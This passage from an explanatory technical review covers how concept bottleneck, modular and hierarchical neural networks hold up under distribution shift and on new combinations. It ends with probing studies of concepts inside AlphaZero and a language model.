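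Most of the bottleneck's advantage came from two tests. When the positive and negative x-rays came from different collections, KnoBo scored 52.3 per cent and the control 31.8. With skin images from Barcelona and Vienna, the scores were 77.5 and 27.9. On average, the control led by half a point on the other four x-ray tests, and KnoBo led by 3.6 points on the other four skin tests. Differences between hospitals may affect a whole image in ways that a fine-tuned network can still exploit, while the answers to 150 medical questions would carry less information about those differences.

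PCBM-h and LaBo are also concept bottleneck models, but they were hardly more robust than the linear classifier. PCBM-h uses the same concepts as KnoBo but adds a black-box path around them, which can carry the misleading cue. LaBo uses the confounded training data to help choose its concepts and takes its concept scores from CLIP. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained concept predictors in KnoBo with CLIP scores, KnoBo's overall score, which also counts ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7 to 69.9 on x-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 on skin lesions.

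On ordinary datasets, with random splits and no deliberate cue, KnoBo came close to the linear classifier on x-rays (73.1 per cent against 73.8) but scored well below the end-to-end Transformer on skin lesions (78.1 per cent against 84.3). Yang and colleagues attribute the gap on skin lesions to a shortage of images for learning the concepts. Completely reversing the cue is also a harsher test than most real moves between hospitals. If the cue had disappeared instead, a model that relied on nothing else would have scored about 50 per cent, and the gaps in the table would be smaller.

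### Corrupted images

Bottlenecks offer much less protection when the whole image deteriorates. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent designs that compute concept scores from CLIP's features. The tests used ten kinds of image corruption, including noise, fog and missing pixels. At the harshest level, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–75 per cent to 27–35 per cent, depending on the model. On birds it fell from 75–78 per cent to 16–29 per cent.

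A linear classifier on the same CLIP features was more accurate than all three concept models on both clean and corrupted images. Even CLIP without training for the task was more accurate than two of the three on corrupted images from each dataset.

Zhang and colleagues traced much of the damage to the concept layer. At the most severe level of corruption, an image's features still pointed in roughly the same direction as those of the clean version, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 on ImageNet (1 would mean no change in direction). Yet the highest-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91 per cent of ImageNet images and 89 to 100 per cent of bird images.

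Part of the reason is that these models rescale each concept score by its usual spread, which can be tiny. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the leading concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Because the usual spread of that score was only 0.00003, the rescaled score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model's answer changed to American egret. The model would still have given the user a list of concepts to explain the wrong answer.

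Image corruption shifts some concepts several times as much as others. When Zhang and colleagues removed the least stable concepts and retrained only the final layer on clean images, accuracy on moderately corrupted images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Models with the same number of concepts removed at random never beat the original models.

### Concepts that depend on the wrong part of the image

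A concept predictor is a network trained end to end on concept labels, so it can learn shortcuts like any other network. Margeloiu and colleagues applied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, to concept bottleneck models trained on bird images. The map for the wing concept covered the entire bird, and the map for leg colour did not pick out the legs. The researchers warn that saliency methods may be poorly suited to this task. The finding is still plausible, because a network can often infer leg colour from the rest of the bird when every training example of a species has the same label. This inference would fail on a new species with familiar plumage but legs of a different colour.

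Concepts that a model discovers without labels are even more vulnerable to differences in the test data. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a model trained on dashboard-camera images. Its concepts mostly captured the background and left out red lights. Training with weak supervision reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Corrections that fail under shift

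An expert's corrections should be especially useful on unfamiliar data, because a radiologist may still recognise a bone spur that the network misses in a noisy x-ray. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that many recent concept models cannot make full use of such corrections.

The problem comes from the extra information these models let past the concepts to make up for incomplete concept lists. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. It computes two such lists from the image x, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

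ĉ = p·c⁺(x) + (1 − p)·c⁻(x).

If an expert confirms that the concept is present, p becomes 1 and ĉ becomes c⁺(x). The model now has the right concept, but c⁺(x) still comes from the noisy image, so the extra information in it may be badly distorted. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In a plain bottleneck, a correction replaces the score with a fixed value, so once an expert has corrected every concept, nothing from the noisy image reaches the final layer, and accuracy is the same as on clean images.

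Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part c̄⁺ and an image-dependent part r⁺(x), and reduces the latter when the concept prediction is uncertain:

c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p))·r⁺(x).

H(p) measures uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5 the image-dependent part disappears, while at p = 0.99 about 92 per cent of it remains. The method works because concept predictions tend to become less certain on unfamiliar images. A predictor that was confidently wrong would let the distorted information through.

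On a version of TravelingBirds with an incomplete concept list, MixCEM was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than a strong earlier embedding model after an expert had corrected all the listed concepts. Its advantage was smaller without expert help. With noise in 5 per cent of the pixels, its accuracy at identifying species was 29.7 per cent, compared with 24.1 per cent for the ordinary embedding model, although both had scored about 74.5 per cent on clean photographs.

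Correcting concepts can also do harm on familiar data. If the answer depends on whether two concepts agree, a model that has both wrong still answers correctly. Correcting only one of them makes the answer wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found more such harm when the concept list was incomplete. Training a model to do well after an expert has corrected every concept did not reliably prevent it. They reduced the harm substantially by also penalising any rise in error from one correction to the next. Anyone using a model with hundreds of concepts is unlikely to check them all, so how it performs after a few corrections matters more in practice than how it performs after every correction.

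### Right answers from wrong concepts

Some systems have named concepts but no concept labels. Their designers write the step from concepts to answer as a logical rule and train the concept predictor only on final answers. This approach is part of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. It relies on the rule to make the network learn the right concepts, but the rule is often too weak to do so. The network can then learn a reasoning shortcut, where it gives correct answers that obey the rule but assigns the wrong meaning to the concepts.

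Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, illustrate this with pairs of handwritten digits. The network must work out the value of each image, and a fixed rule adds the two values. Suppose the training set has only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. The correct values fit, but so does this assignment:

2 → 4, 3 → 1, 4 → 3, 5 → 6.

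It gives 3 + 6 = 9 for the first pair and 1 + 4 = 5 for the second, so the training error is zero. For a new pair, a 2 and a 4, it gives 4 + 3 = 7 instead of 6.

The image of a 4 can take any value from 0 to 9 if the 5 makes up the difference, and the 3 can take any value from 0 to 5 if the 2 makes up the difference. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 assignments that fit the data, only one of which is correct. More copies of the same two pairs would not help, however many handwriting styles they included. Two new kinds of example would rule out the other 59. A pair of 4s with the answer 8 fixes the 4 and therefore the 5, and a 2 and a 4 with the answer 6 fixes the 2 and therefore the 3. Labelling one 4 and one 2 would also work.

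Marconato and colleagues give a more serious example from driving. A car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights always makes the car stop when it should, so its training error does not reveal the confusion. The same network could then be used in an emergency vehicle, which may pass a red light if no pedestrian is in the road. When someone is crossing, the network outputs "red light, no pedestrian", and the rule lets the vehicle proceed.

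The problem gets worse if the model also has to learn the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model learns to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even. The model can score perfectly on these by reducing each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives the correct answers, 0, 0 and 1. For an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, so the model gets every such pair wrong. In the paper's experiments, remedies that work when the rule is fixed often failed when the model had to learn it.

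*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows that, in general, a model cannot identify the correct concepts from final answers alone. Giving each concept a place in the architecture therefore does not replace concept labels, but a few labels may be enough. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train the network to take into account how similar each input is to a handful of labelled examples. They report significantly better concepts on artificial tasks and on a driving dataset.

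### When a bottleneck helps

A bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts in effect splits the prediction into two factors,

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | c) × P(c | x),

where the sum runs over all combinations of concepts c. To benefit under a shift, the model needs P(y | c) to stay the same. A new background or a new scanner usually leaves it unchanged, since a cuckoo has the same wings in a coffee shop. A hospital that grades the same bone spurs more severely changes it, and then perfect concept predictions would still produce wrong grades.

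The concept predictions must also lose less accuracy under the shift than a direct prediction of the answer would. This holds for TravelingBirds because many species share each attribute, and for KnoBo because its concept predictors learned from separate images without the misleading cue. Noise and blur damage the evidence for both the concepts and the answer, so the concept predictions have no such advantage.

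How strongly concept errors affect the answer depends on the rule that combines the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a model checks a completed Sudoku through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. One wrong concept makes the model reject a valid board. If each concept is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently, the model rejects 24 per cent of valid boards, and if a shift in the test data raises that rate to 2 per cent, it rejects 42 per cent. A rule that tolerates a few mistakes, such as a weighted sum of many concepts, would lose less accuracy.

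When the concept list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck loses accuracy on data similar to the training data. The alternative, adding a path that bypasses the concepts, can let the model use the misleading cue, as happened with PCBM-h.

The published evidence covers few kinds of data. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used the same bird dataset, which has noisy and missing concept labels. They propose artificial datasets, including images of robots, in which researchers can control the labelling rule and the quality of the labels, or leave robots with one type of foot out of training. For a particular application, a developer can learn more from a small labelled sample of the new data. If the model predicts concepts in that sample about as accurately as before, and the true concepts still predict the answer, a bottleneck is likely to remain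 accurate, whether or not an end-to-end model does.

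## Modular and hierarchical architectures on new combinations

A concept bottleneck model combines its concepts in the same way for every input, but questions about pictures need different combinations. Someone who can answer "Is the cat left of the dog?" and "Is the cup above the book?" can also answer "Is the cup left of the dog?", even if they have never been asked it before. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (Li, 2022) describes a long dispute over whether neural networks can do the same. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that they cannot.

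One response is a modular architecture, a network divided into parts that are meant to do separate jobs and can be recombined. In 2016 Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which assemble small trainable networks into a new network for each question.

### Three modules for one question

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested a simple version with three modules. For the question about the cat and the dog, an ordinary image network first turns the picture into a grid of features. One module, set to "cat", and another, set to "dog", each process that grid. A third module, set to "left of", takes both outputs, and a small classifier turns its result into yes or no:

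answer = classifier(f_left(f_cat(image), f_dog(image))).

Ideally, f_cat learns to locate cats, f_dog learns to locate dogs, and f_left learns to compare two positions regardless of what is there. The model could then answer a question about a cup and a dog without further training. However, nobody labels the positions. All the modules train together on yes-or-no answers, so the only concept structure comes from the architecture. The designers choose the layout (which module feeds which) and assign a word to each module.

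The test used pictures of five scattered letters and digits instead of animals. With 36 symbols and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions pair each first symbol with only one second symbol, so training covers 144 questions and the test covers the other 4,896. Every training set contains a million examples, which is about 7,000 pictures per question in this version. The experiment therefore varies the number of different questions in training while keeping the amount of data fixed.

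The modular network made almost no mistakes, even in the hardest version. FiLM and MAC, two general-purpose designs for answering questions about images, had error rates of 34.7 and 13.7 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent when training covered every pair. MAC also did very well on the hardest version in 3 of 15 runs, in which it had learned without help to devote one unit to each of the two symbols in the question.

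Dividing a network into modules was not enough for it to handle new combinations. Bahdanau and colleagues connected the same three modules in a chain, where the first symbol's module receives the picture and passes its output to the second symbol's module, which passes its own output to the relation's module. The chain did barely better than guessing on the hardest version, and it still failed when each symbol had 18 partners. The "dog" module receives only the "cat" module's output, so if "cat" always comes with "dog" in training, the two modules may learn the pair as a unit. That doesn't help when a question pairs the cat with a cup.

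### When training has to find the layout

The branching layout, or tree, is knowledge that the designers put in. To find out whether a network could discover it, Bahdanau and colleagues let training choose between the tree and the chain. Their model computes both answers and mixes them:

P(yes) = p × P(yes | tree) + (1 − p) × P(yes | chain).

Gradient descent adjusts p along with the other weights. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for different starting values of p. "Separate" modules use different weights for each word, while "shared" modules use the same weights for all words and rescale the features for each word.

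| Starting value of p | Separate, 1 partner | Separate, 18 partners | Shared, 1 partner | Shared, 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.9 | 4.0 | 47.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When p started at 0.1, most runs never switched to the tree layout. Both layouts can probably fit the training questions, and if so, lowering the training error does little to favour the tree. A more realistic task has a vast number of possible layouts, so the right one would start with a probability far below 0.1.

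The researchers also fixed the tree and had the model learn which words each module should respond to. With one partner per symbol, the average error was 27.2 per cent. With two partners, nine out of ten runs were almost perfect, so slightly more varied questions replaced knowledge the designers would otherwise have had to supply. Variety helped less with the layout, where the outcome still depended on the starting value of p even with 18 partners.

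Earlier module networks that predicted a layout for each question needed several thousand correct layouts as training examples. These layouts are a form of concept supervision because they specify which steps the network should take.

### How finely to divide the network

Designers also have to decide which parts of the network to separate. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) tested this with handwritten digits that varied in colour, size and brightness. The networks were trained on only some of the 450 combinations of these properties. The researchers gave every network the correct layout and varied the number of separate parts at each stage: the image encoder that extracts features, the modules in the middle, and the final classifier.

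Most module networks use one image encoder for all their modules. D'Amario and colleagues got the best results on new combinations with a separate encoder for each group of properties, such as one for all the colours and another for all the digits. In some cases, accuracy differed by about 15 percentage points between designs. A network with separate parts for each value, such as red or green, did clearly worse than one divided by group. Ten times as many examples of the same combinations did not raise accuracy, so the gap was not due to each part receiving too little data.

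The researchers then applied the idea to computer-generated scenes of solid objects, in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test. Separate encoders raised an existing module network's accuracy on the swapped colours from 73.2 to 77.3 per cent. Accuracy at naming an object's shape rose from 40 to 52 per cent, but accuracy at judging whether two objects had the same shape fell from 89 to 79 per cent. On scenes like those in training, overall accuracy fell from 98.0 to 94.4 per cent. The gain on new combinations closed only a small part of the original gap between them and familiar ones.

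Even the correct layout helped less when the training pictures were less varied. D'Amario and colleagues repeated the test with letters and digits, but each training picture contained only the two symbols in the question, and each symbol always appeared with the same partner. The tree network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 84 and 89 per cent, depending on the type of module.

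### Modules with labelled outputs

In the experiments so far, the modules learned from final answers. Ruis and Lake (2022), in *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, instead trained each module separately on correct inputs and outputs, so their network combines concept supervision with a modular architecture. In their task, an agent on a grid follows commands such as "push a circle cautiously", where "cautiously" means looking both ways before every step. One module finds the agent and the target, another plans a path, another decides how far to push or pull, and the last rewrites the actions to fit the adverb.

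They also generated training data with 150 artificial adverbs. The table shows the percentage of commands for which the whole sequence of actions was correct, averaged over five runs. In the first test, the network has learned to push and walk while spinning and now has to pull while spinning. In the second, it has seen only five examples of "cautiously". The third involves yellow squares, which the training commands never call "yellow squares", and the last requires movement in a new direction.

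| Test | Ordinary network | Modules only | Extra adverbs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull while spinning | 19.0 | 25.9 | 25.3 | 76.8 |
| "Cautiously" from five examples | 1.1 | 11.4 | 76.3 | 80.0 |
| Yellow squares | 30.1 | 59.7 | 22.9 | 59.7 |
| New direction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Modules and extra adverbs together helped with pulling while spinning, although results varied widely between runs. Neither helped much alone. For "cautiously", nearly all the benefit came from the extra adverbs. Adding just one similar adverb, which required the same glances in the opposite order, produced almost all of the improvement. Ruis and Lake suspect that the models were imitating the closest familiar adverb instead of applying a general rule.

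Their modular network was not the best design for every new combination. Three systems from other research groups scored at least 95 per cent on yellow squares. The study also lacks a control like Koh and colleagues' multitask model, such as an ordinary network trained to predict the agent's position and path as extra targets. Some of the modules' benefit could therefore come from the position and path labels rather than from the modular structure.

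### Learned modules that do not specialise

A network with the right number of modules may still not give each one a separate job. Specialisation is the degree to which each module does one identifiable job, and it is hard to measure on photographs because nobody knows exactly which jobs the task contains. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, therefore used artificial tasks with known rules. In the simplest, each example has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a code c that says which rule applies:

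y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂.

One rule might add the two numbers and another might subtract them. The tasks had between 2 and 32 rules, and the modular systems had one module per rule. Each module m proposes an answer y_m, and the system's output is the weighted sum

y = Σ_m p_m y_m,

where p_m is the share given to module m.

The study compared a single large network, called monolithic, with three modular systems. The standard modular system learns to set how much each module contributes based on the whole input. A second version learns to set these shares from the rule code alone, so the numbers in the input cannot affect them. In the perfectly specialised system, the designers assign each rule to its own module.

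In about 20,000 training runs, the perfectly specialised system usually did best, and its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. The standard modular system usually beat the monolithic network, though often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network did about as well and sometimes better. Using only the rule code to set the shares helped but still fell short of perfect specialisation.

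The standard system gained little because its modules did not divide up the rules properly. Mittal and colleagues used several measures of this, including

1 − I(m; r)/log R,

where R is the number of rules and I(m; r) is the information that the active module gives about the rule. The score is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 if the choice of module is unrelated to the rule. Suppose there are four equally common rules. Two modules handle one rule each, another handles the remaining two, and the last is never active. The active module then gives 1.5 bits of information out of a possible 2, so the score is 0.25.

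An idle module like this one is an example of collapse, which became more common as the number of rules increased. Developers can add a penalty that spreads work evenly across modules, but this does not guarantee that the modules specialise. Choosing modules at random also uses them all equally, yet gives a score of 1.

These experiments used new examples at every training step, so they cannot show whether specialisation saves data. The out-of-distribution tests used more widely spread inputs or sequences of different lengths, not new combinations like the cat and the cup. The experiments do show that gradient descent can fail to find a perfectly specialised solution even when the modular network has one. Similarly, Glasmachers' modules hampered one another although each could learn its own task.

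### Why training mixes the jobs together

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, offer an explanation based on networks simple enough to analyse exactly. For example, eight objects might each be large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives an object's three features and a code that identifies that object. Some of its outputs depend only on the shared features, while others are specific to one object.

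A linear rule based on the three shared features needs only three suitable examples. Three objects picked at random are enough 57 per cent of the time, and four are enough 91 per cent. A rule based on the identity codes needs all eight objects, because learning about one code does not help the network with another. Both rules fit the full training set equally well, but only the shared-feature rule can extend to unfamiliar objects.

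Gradient descent uses both. It first learns the strongest pattern linking inputs to outputs, and in these tasks that pattern includes the shared features as well as the identity codes. Jarvis and colleagues proved that an ordinary linear network never fully separates them. With n shared features and k identity codes of strength r per object, their formulas imply that the share of a feature output that comes from the features themselves is

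2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + kr²).

For eight objects with one code each and r = 1, the proper share of the signal is 8/9, and the other ninth comes from the object's identity. If the codes are five times as strong, the proper share falls to 8/33, or about a quarter. The definition of failure is strict, since a network that gets 8/9 of its signal from the right source could still identify the colour of an unfamiliar object.

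Splitting the network into modules by output removes some of the mixing, but a module that still receives identity codes will use them. In the theory, full specialisation requires a module to receive only the shared features and predict only the outputs that depend on them. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise red. If many red objects in training are Ferraris, the module may learn to detect the logo and later fail to recognise a red ball.

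An experiment tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits side by side. The networks had to name each digit and assign one of 1,000 labels to the whole number. A network that shared layers between the two tasks generalised poorly when naming the digits, while one with separate layers for each task made almost no naming errors on test images. Both sets of separate layers received the complete image, so useful specialisation can emerge without the perfect separation that the theory requires.

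The designers still had to know which outputs belonged together, as was also true of the tree layout and of the perfectly specialised system in Mittal and colleagues' experiments. These results are evidence that the right structure helps when someone supplies it, but networks that had to learn the structure often learned a different one that fitted the training data.

### More combinations instead of modules

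An alternative is to train an ordinary network on more combinations, but early results were mixed. *-CFQ* (2020) found that larger training sets continued to help a model interpret database questions, but new combinations remained difficult at every size tested. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study in which fine-tuning larger language models did not improve results on new combinations, or even made them worse.

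Later experiments separated the amount of data from its variety. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained a standard image network to name two properties of each image, such as colour and shape. They varied how many values each property had and how many pairings each value appeared in during training. With three values per property and one pairing per value (for example, only red squares, yellow ellipses and blue hearts), accuracy fell by 60 to 80 per cent on new pairings. Training on four times as many images of the same pairings did not close the gap.

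Training on more pairings of the two properties improved the network's accuracy on pairings it had not seen. When training covered over three-quarters of the pairings, the network was more than 90 per cent accurate on the rest in most of the datasets. The network had labels for both properties throughout, so concept labels alone did not teach it to separate the properties when they were correlated in the training images.

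Uselis and colleagues found that networks that generalised well represented each image roughly as the sum of a part for each property:

u(blue, circle) = u(blue) + u(circle).

With such a representation, a few pairings are enough to work out the others. For example,

u(blue, circle) = u(red, circle) + u(blue, square) − u(red, square).

The researchers proved that, under ideal conditions, two pairings per value are enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 pairings. However, their networks formed this structure clearly only after training on most of the pairings. Networks pretrained on large image collections already had part of the structure and did better, but they still made mistakes on new pairings. Even a collection of 400 million captioned images contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a melted apple.

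Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, got more favourable results from ordinary networks. They built each task by adding together one or more blocks of weights, called modules, from a fixed set. The network receives an input and a description of the task, such as "use module A and module B", and has to produce the output that this combination would give. In one experiment, with up to three modules per task from a set of 16, the network's predictions explained between 95 and 100 per cent of the variation in the correct outputs on combinations absent from training, depending on how the description presented the task. It did almost as well when it had to infer the task from examples.

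Larger networks generalised better, although they also had more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues suggest this is because, as blocks are added, memorising requires a much larger network than representing the general rule. Doubling the number of blocks from 16 to 32 raises the number of three-block combinations from 560 to 4,960, and a network that memorised them would have to grow with that number. The researchers proved that an ordinary network can represent that rule with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of blocks, and their experiments suggest that gradient descent can find this solution. The number of training tasks needed also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

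This works only if the training tasks cover the blocks well enough. A network cannot learn a block that never appears, and it generalised poorly when the blocks formed separate groups that never mixed, such as blocks 1 to 8 and blocks 9 to 16. Training drew fresh inputs throughout, so the experiments measure how many different tasks a network needs, not how many examples.

The two studies disagree about how much variety is enough, probably in part because their tasks differ. In most of Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, the network receives a description of the parts, while the image network must separate colour from shape in the pixels. Both studies still weaken the claim that systematic generalisation requires a modular architecture. Training on varied combinations may be simpler than designing modules if those combinations are easy to produce. A correct module layout is still valuable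 when some combinations are rare or dangerous to collect, since Bahdanau and colleagues' tree network needed only one partner per symbol.

### A hierarchy that contributed little

In a hierarchical architecture, the modules work at different levels. For example, one might make a plan and another carry it out. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes such a network, called HRM. It drew wide attention for its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. HRM solved 41 per cent of the public test puzzles with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training puzzles.

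HRM has a fast module, L, and a slow module, H. If z_L and z_H are their current states and x is the puzzle, each step updates the fast state,

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x),

and every second step also updates the slow one,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

H is meant to form an overall plan while L works out the details. However, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that the two modules have the same architecture and differ only in their starting weights and their place in the schedule. Nobody labels plans or details, so training determines whether the modules take on those roles, as in Mittal and colleagues' standard modular system.

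ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that HRM scored 32 per cent on the hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then changed the model's parts one at a time. But when the researchers replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, accuracy on the public puzzles was within about 5 percentage points of HRM's. They had not tuned the Transformer's settings, and HRM used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

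A loop around the modules mattered much more. HRM produces a complete answer, then feeds it back in and refines it, up to 16 times. Allowing one refinement during training raised accuracy by 13 points over none, and going from one pass to eight doubled accuracy. The benefit came mostly from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one.

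ARC Prize also found that HRM transferred little from one puzzle to another. HRM trains on the example pairs of the test puzzles, though not on their answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from training, the score fell only from 41 to 31 per cent. HRM identifies each puzzle by a learned code, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it did not learn in training. Its score is therefore weak evidence about systematic generalisation, however much the modules contribute to that score.

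Other experiments support the finding about the hierarchy. In a later study with an almost identical title, *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), removing the slow module and making the fast one deeper gave similar results. The Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), uses one small network instead of two. According to ARC Prize, it has about 7 million weights and solves about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues attribute much of that score to a procedure outside the network that runs it on many rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each puzzle and takes a majority vote.

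### A hierarchy learned from text

Learned hierarchies can be more useful when the architecture forces the levels to do different work. Most language models read text as tokens, which a separate program produces by splitting the text using a fixed vocabulary. H-Net, which Sukjun Hwang, Brandon Wang and Albert Gu introduced in July 2025, reads raw bytes and learns where to split them. A small network processes the bytes and starts a new chunk wherever its internal representation changes enough from one byte to the next. A larger network then processes the chunks, and another small network uses the output to predict the next byte.

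These parts all train together, with no labels for words or phrases. The designers still choose the number of levels and a target for the average chunk length. The larger network receives one item per chunk, so it has to work with longer pieces of text than the small networks do. In HRM, both modules process the whole puzzle at the same level of detail.

With equal data and computation, H-Net predicted text better than a Transformer that used tokens, and a version with two levels of chunks matched a Transformer twice its size. On DNA, which has no obvious equivalent of words, H-Net used data nearly four times as efficiently as the models it was compared with. These results are evidence that a learned hierarchy can reduce the number of examples a model needs, but they come from data similar to the training data, so they don't show whether the hierarchy helps with new combinations.

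## What concepts end-to-end models form by themselves

H-Net has a built-in place for chunks of text and only has to learn where they begin and end. Most networks have no built-in place for intermediate concepts, but they may form some anyway. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether they do.

### Reading activity and changing it

They have two main methods. In probing, they freeze the network, record the activity z of one layer on many inputs, and train a simple predictor on it, such as

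ĉ = w·z + b,

to match the true concept c. If ĉ is accurate on new inputs, the layer contains information about the concept in a form that is easy to read. In an intervention, they change z while the network runs and watch the answer. If a network uses wing colour, replacing its activity for red wings with its activity for brown wings should move the answer towards species with brown wings.

Probing is weaker evidence than intervention. If a probe accurately predicts "webbed feet" from a bird network's internal activity, the network may have detected feet, or it may have detected water, which often appears in the same photographs. The network may also carry the information without using it to name the species. Testing whether the answer depends on that activity requires an intervention, which changes the activity and checks whether the answer changes.

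### Bird attributes and bone spurs

Koh and colleagues used linear probes to look for concepts in their standard end-to-end model, which had not been trained on concept labels. The probes got 9.3 per cent of the bird attributes wrong, or about ten of the 112 for each photograph, while the bottleneck models got just over 3 per cent wrong. On x-rays, the probes' average concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. The researchers conclude that anyone who knows which concepts matter should train on them rather than hope to recover them later.

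The bird result is hard to interpret because the attribute labels describe species, so a model that can name the species implicitly has all its attributes. The standard model named the wrong species for 17.5 per cent of photographs. If the wrong species typically shared three-quarters of its attributes with the right one, looking up the predicted species in the attribute table would get only about 4 per cent of attributes wrong. A linear probe can therefore miss information that the network has. But the lookup would give the right wing attributes even if the network had never used the wings to identify the species.

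The x-ray labels describe individual images, so the x-ray gap is better evidence that ordinary training leaves out some human concepts or stores them in a less accessible form. But the comparison favours the bottlenecks, because concept labels were used to train their whole network but only one layer of weights in the probe.

### Chess concepts without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its network takes a position and learns to predict the moves that a search procedure preferred and the outcome of the game, so nobody supplied a target for any chess concept.

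In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network layer by layer at many points in a training run of a million steps. They defined 116 concepts themselves, such as whether a piece is pinned, and took others from the handwritten evaluation function of the chess program Stockfish 8. The probes could predict many of these concepts accurately. After 64,000 training steps, a linear probe on the tenth layer could explain over 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position.

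The board already contains all the information about a position, so a layer can only make that information easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw board and found that many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board. They also trained probes on random targets to check that the method could not find just any pattern.

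Some concepts looked like intermediate steps. Probe accuracy for threats and for differences in material peaked in an early layer of the trained network and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used this information and discarded it, or re-encoded it in a form a linear probe cannot read. The probes did poorly on several concepts about pawns.

The network's concepts also differed slightly from the human ones. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish's score. In all 12 where the probe scored White higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search handles them, whereas AlphaZero's network appears to look at least one move ahead.

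McGrath and colleagues note that probes show only correlation, and that intervening on a single concept in chess is difficult because concepts are linked on the board. If a threatened queen is shielding its king, for example, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Researchers could alter the network's activity directly, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and the later layers could then produce nonsense.

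A network can also form useful concepts that people have no name for, which a list of human concepts would leave out. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games. It describes extracting new chess concepts from the network and testing whether four of the world's top grandmasters could understand and apply them.

### An unstated step on the way to Austin

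Interventions have confirmed an intermediate step in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin" without first writing "Texas", so it might work out the state internally or have memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

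A single neuron in an end-to-end model usually responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers traced which features activated which others and found a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" together to "Austin". They also found a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside it.

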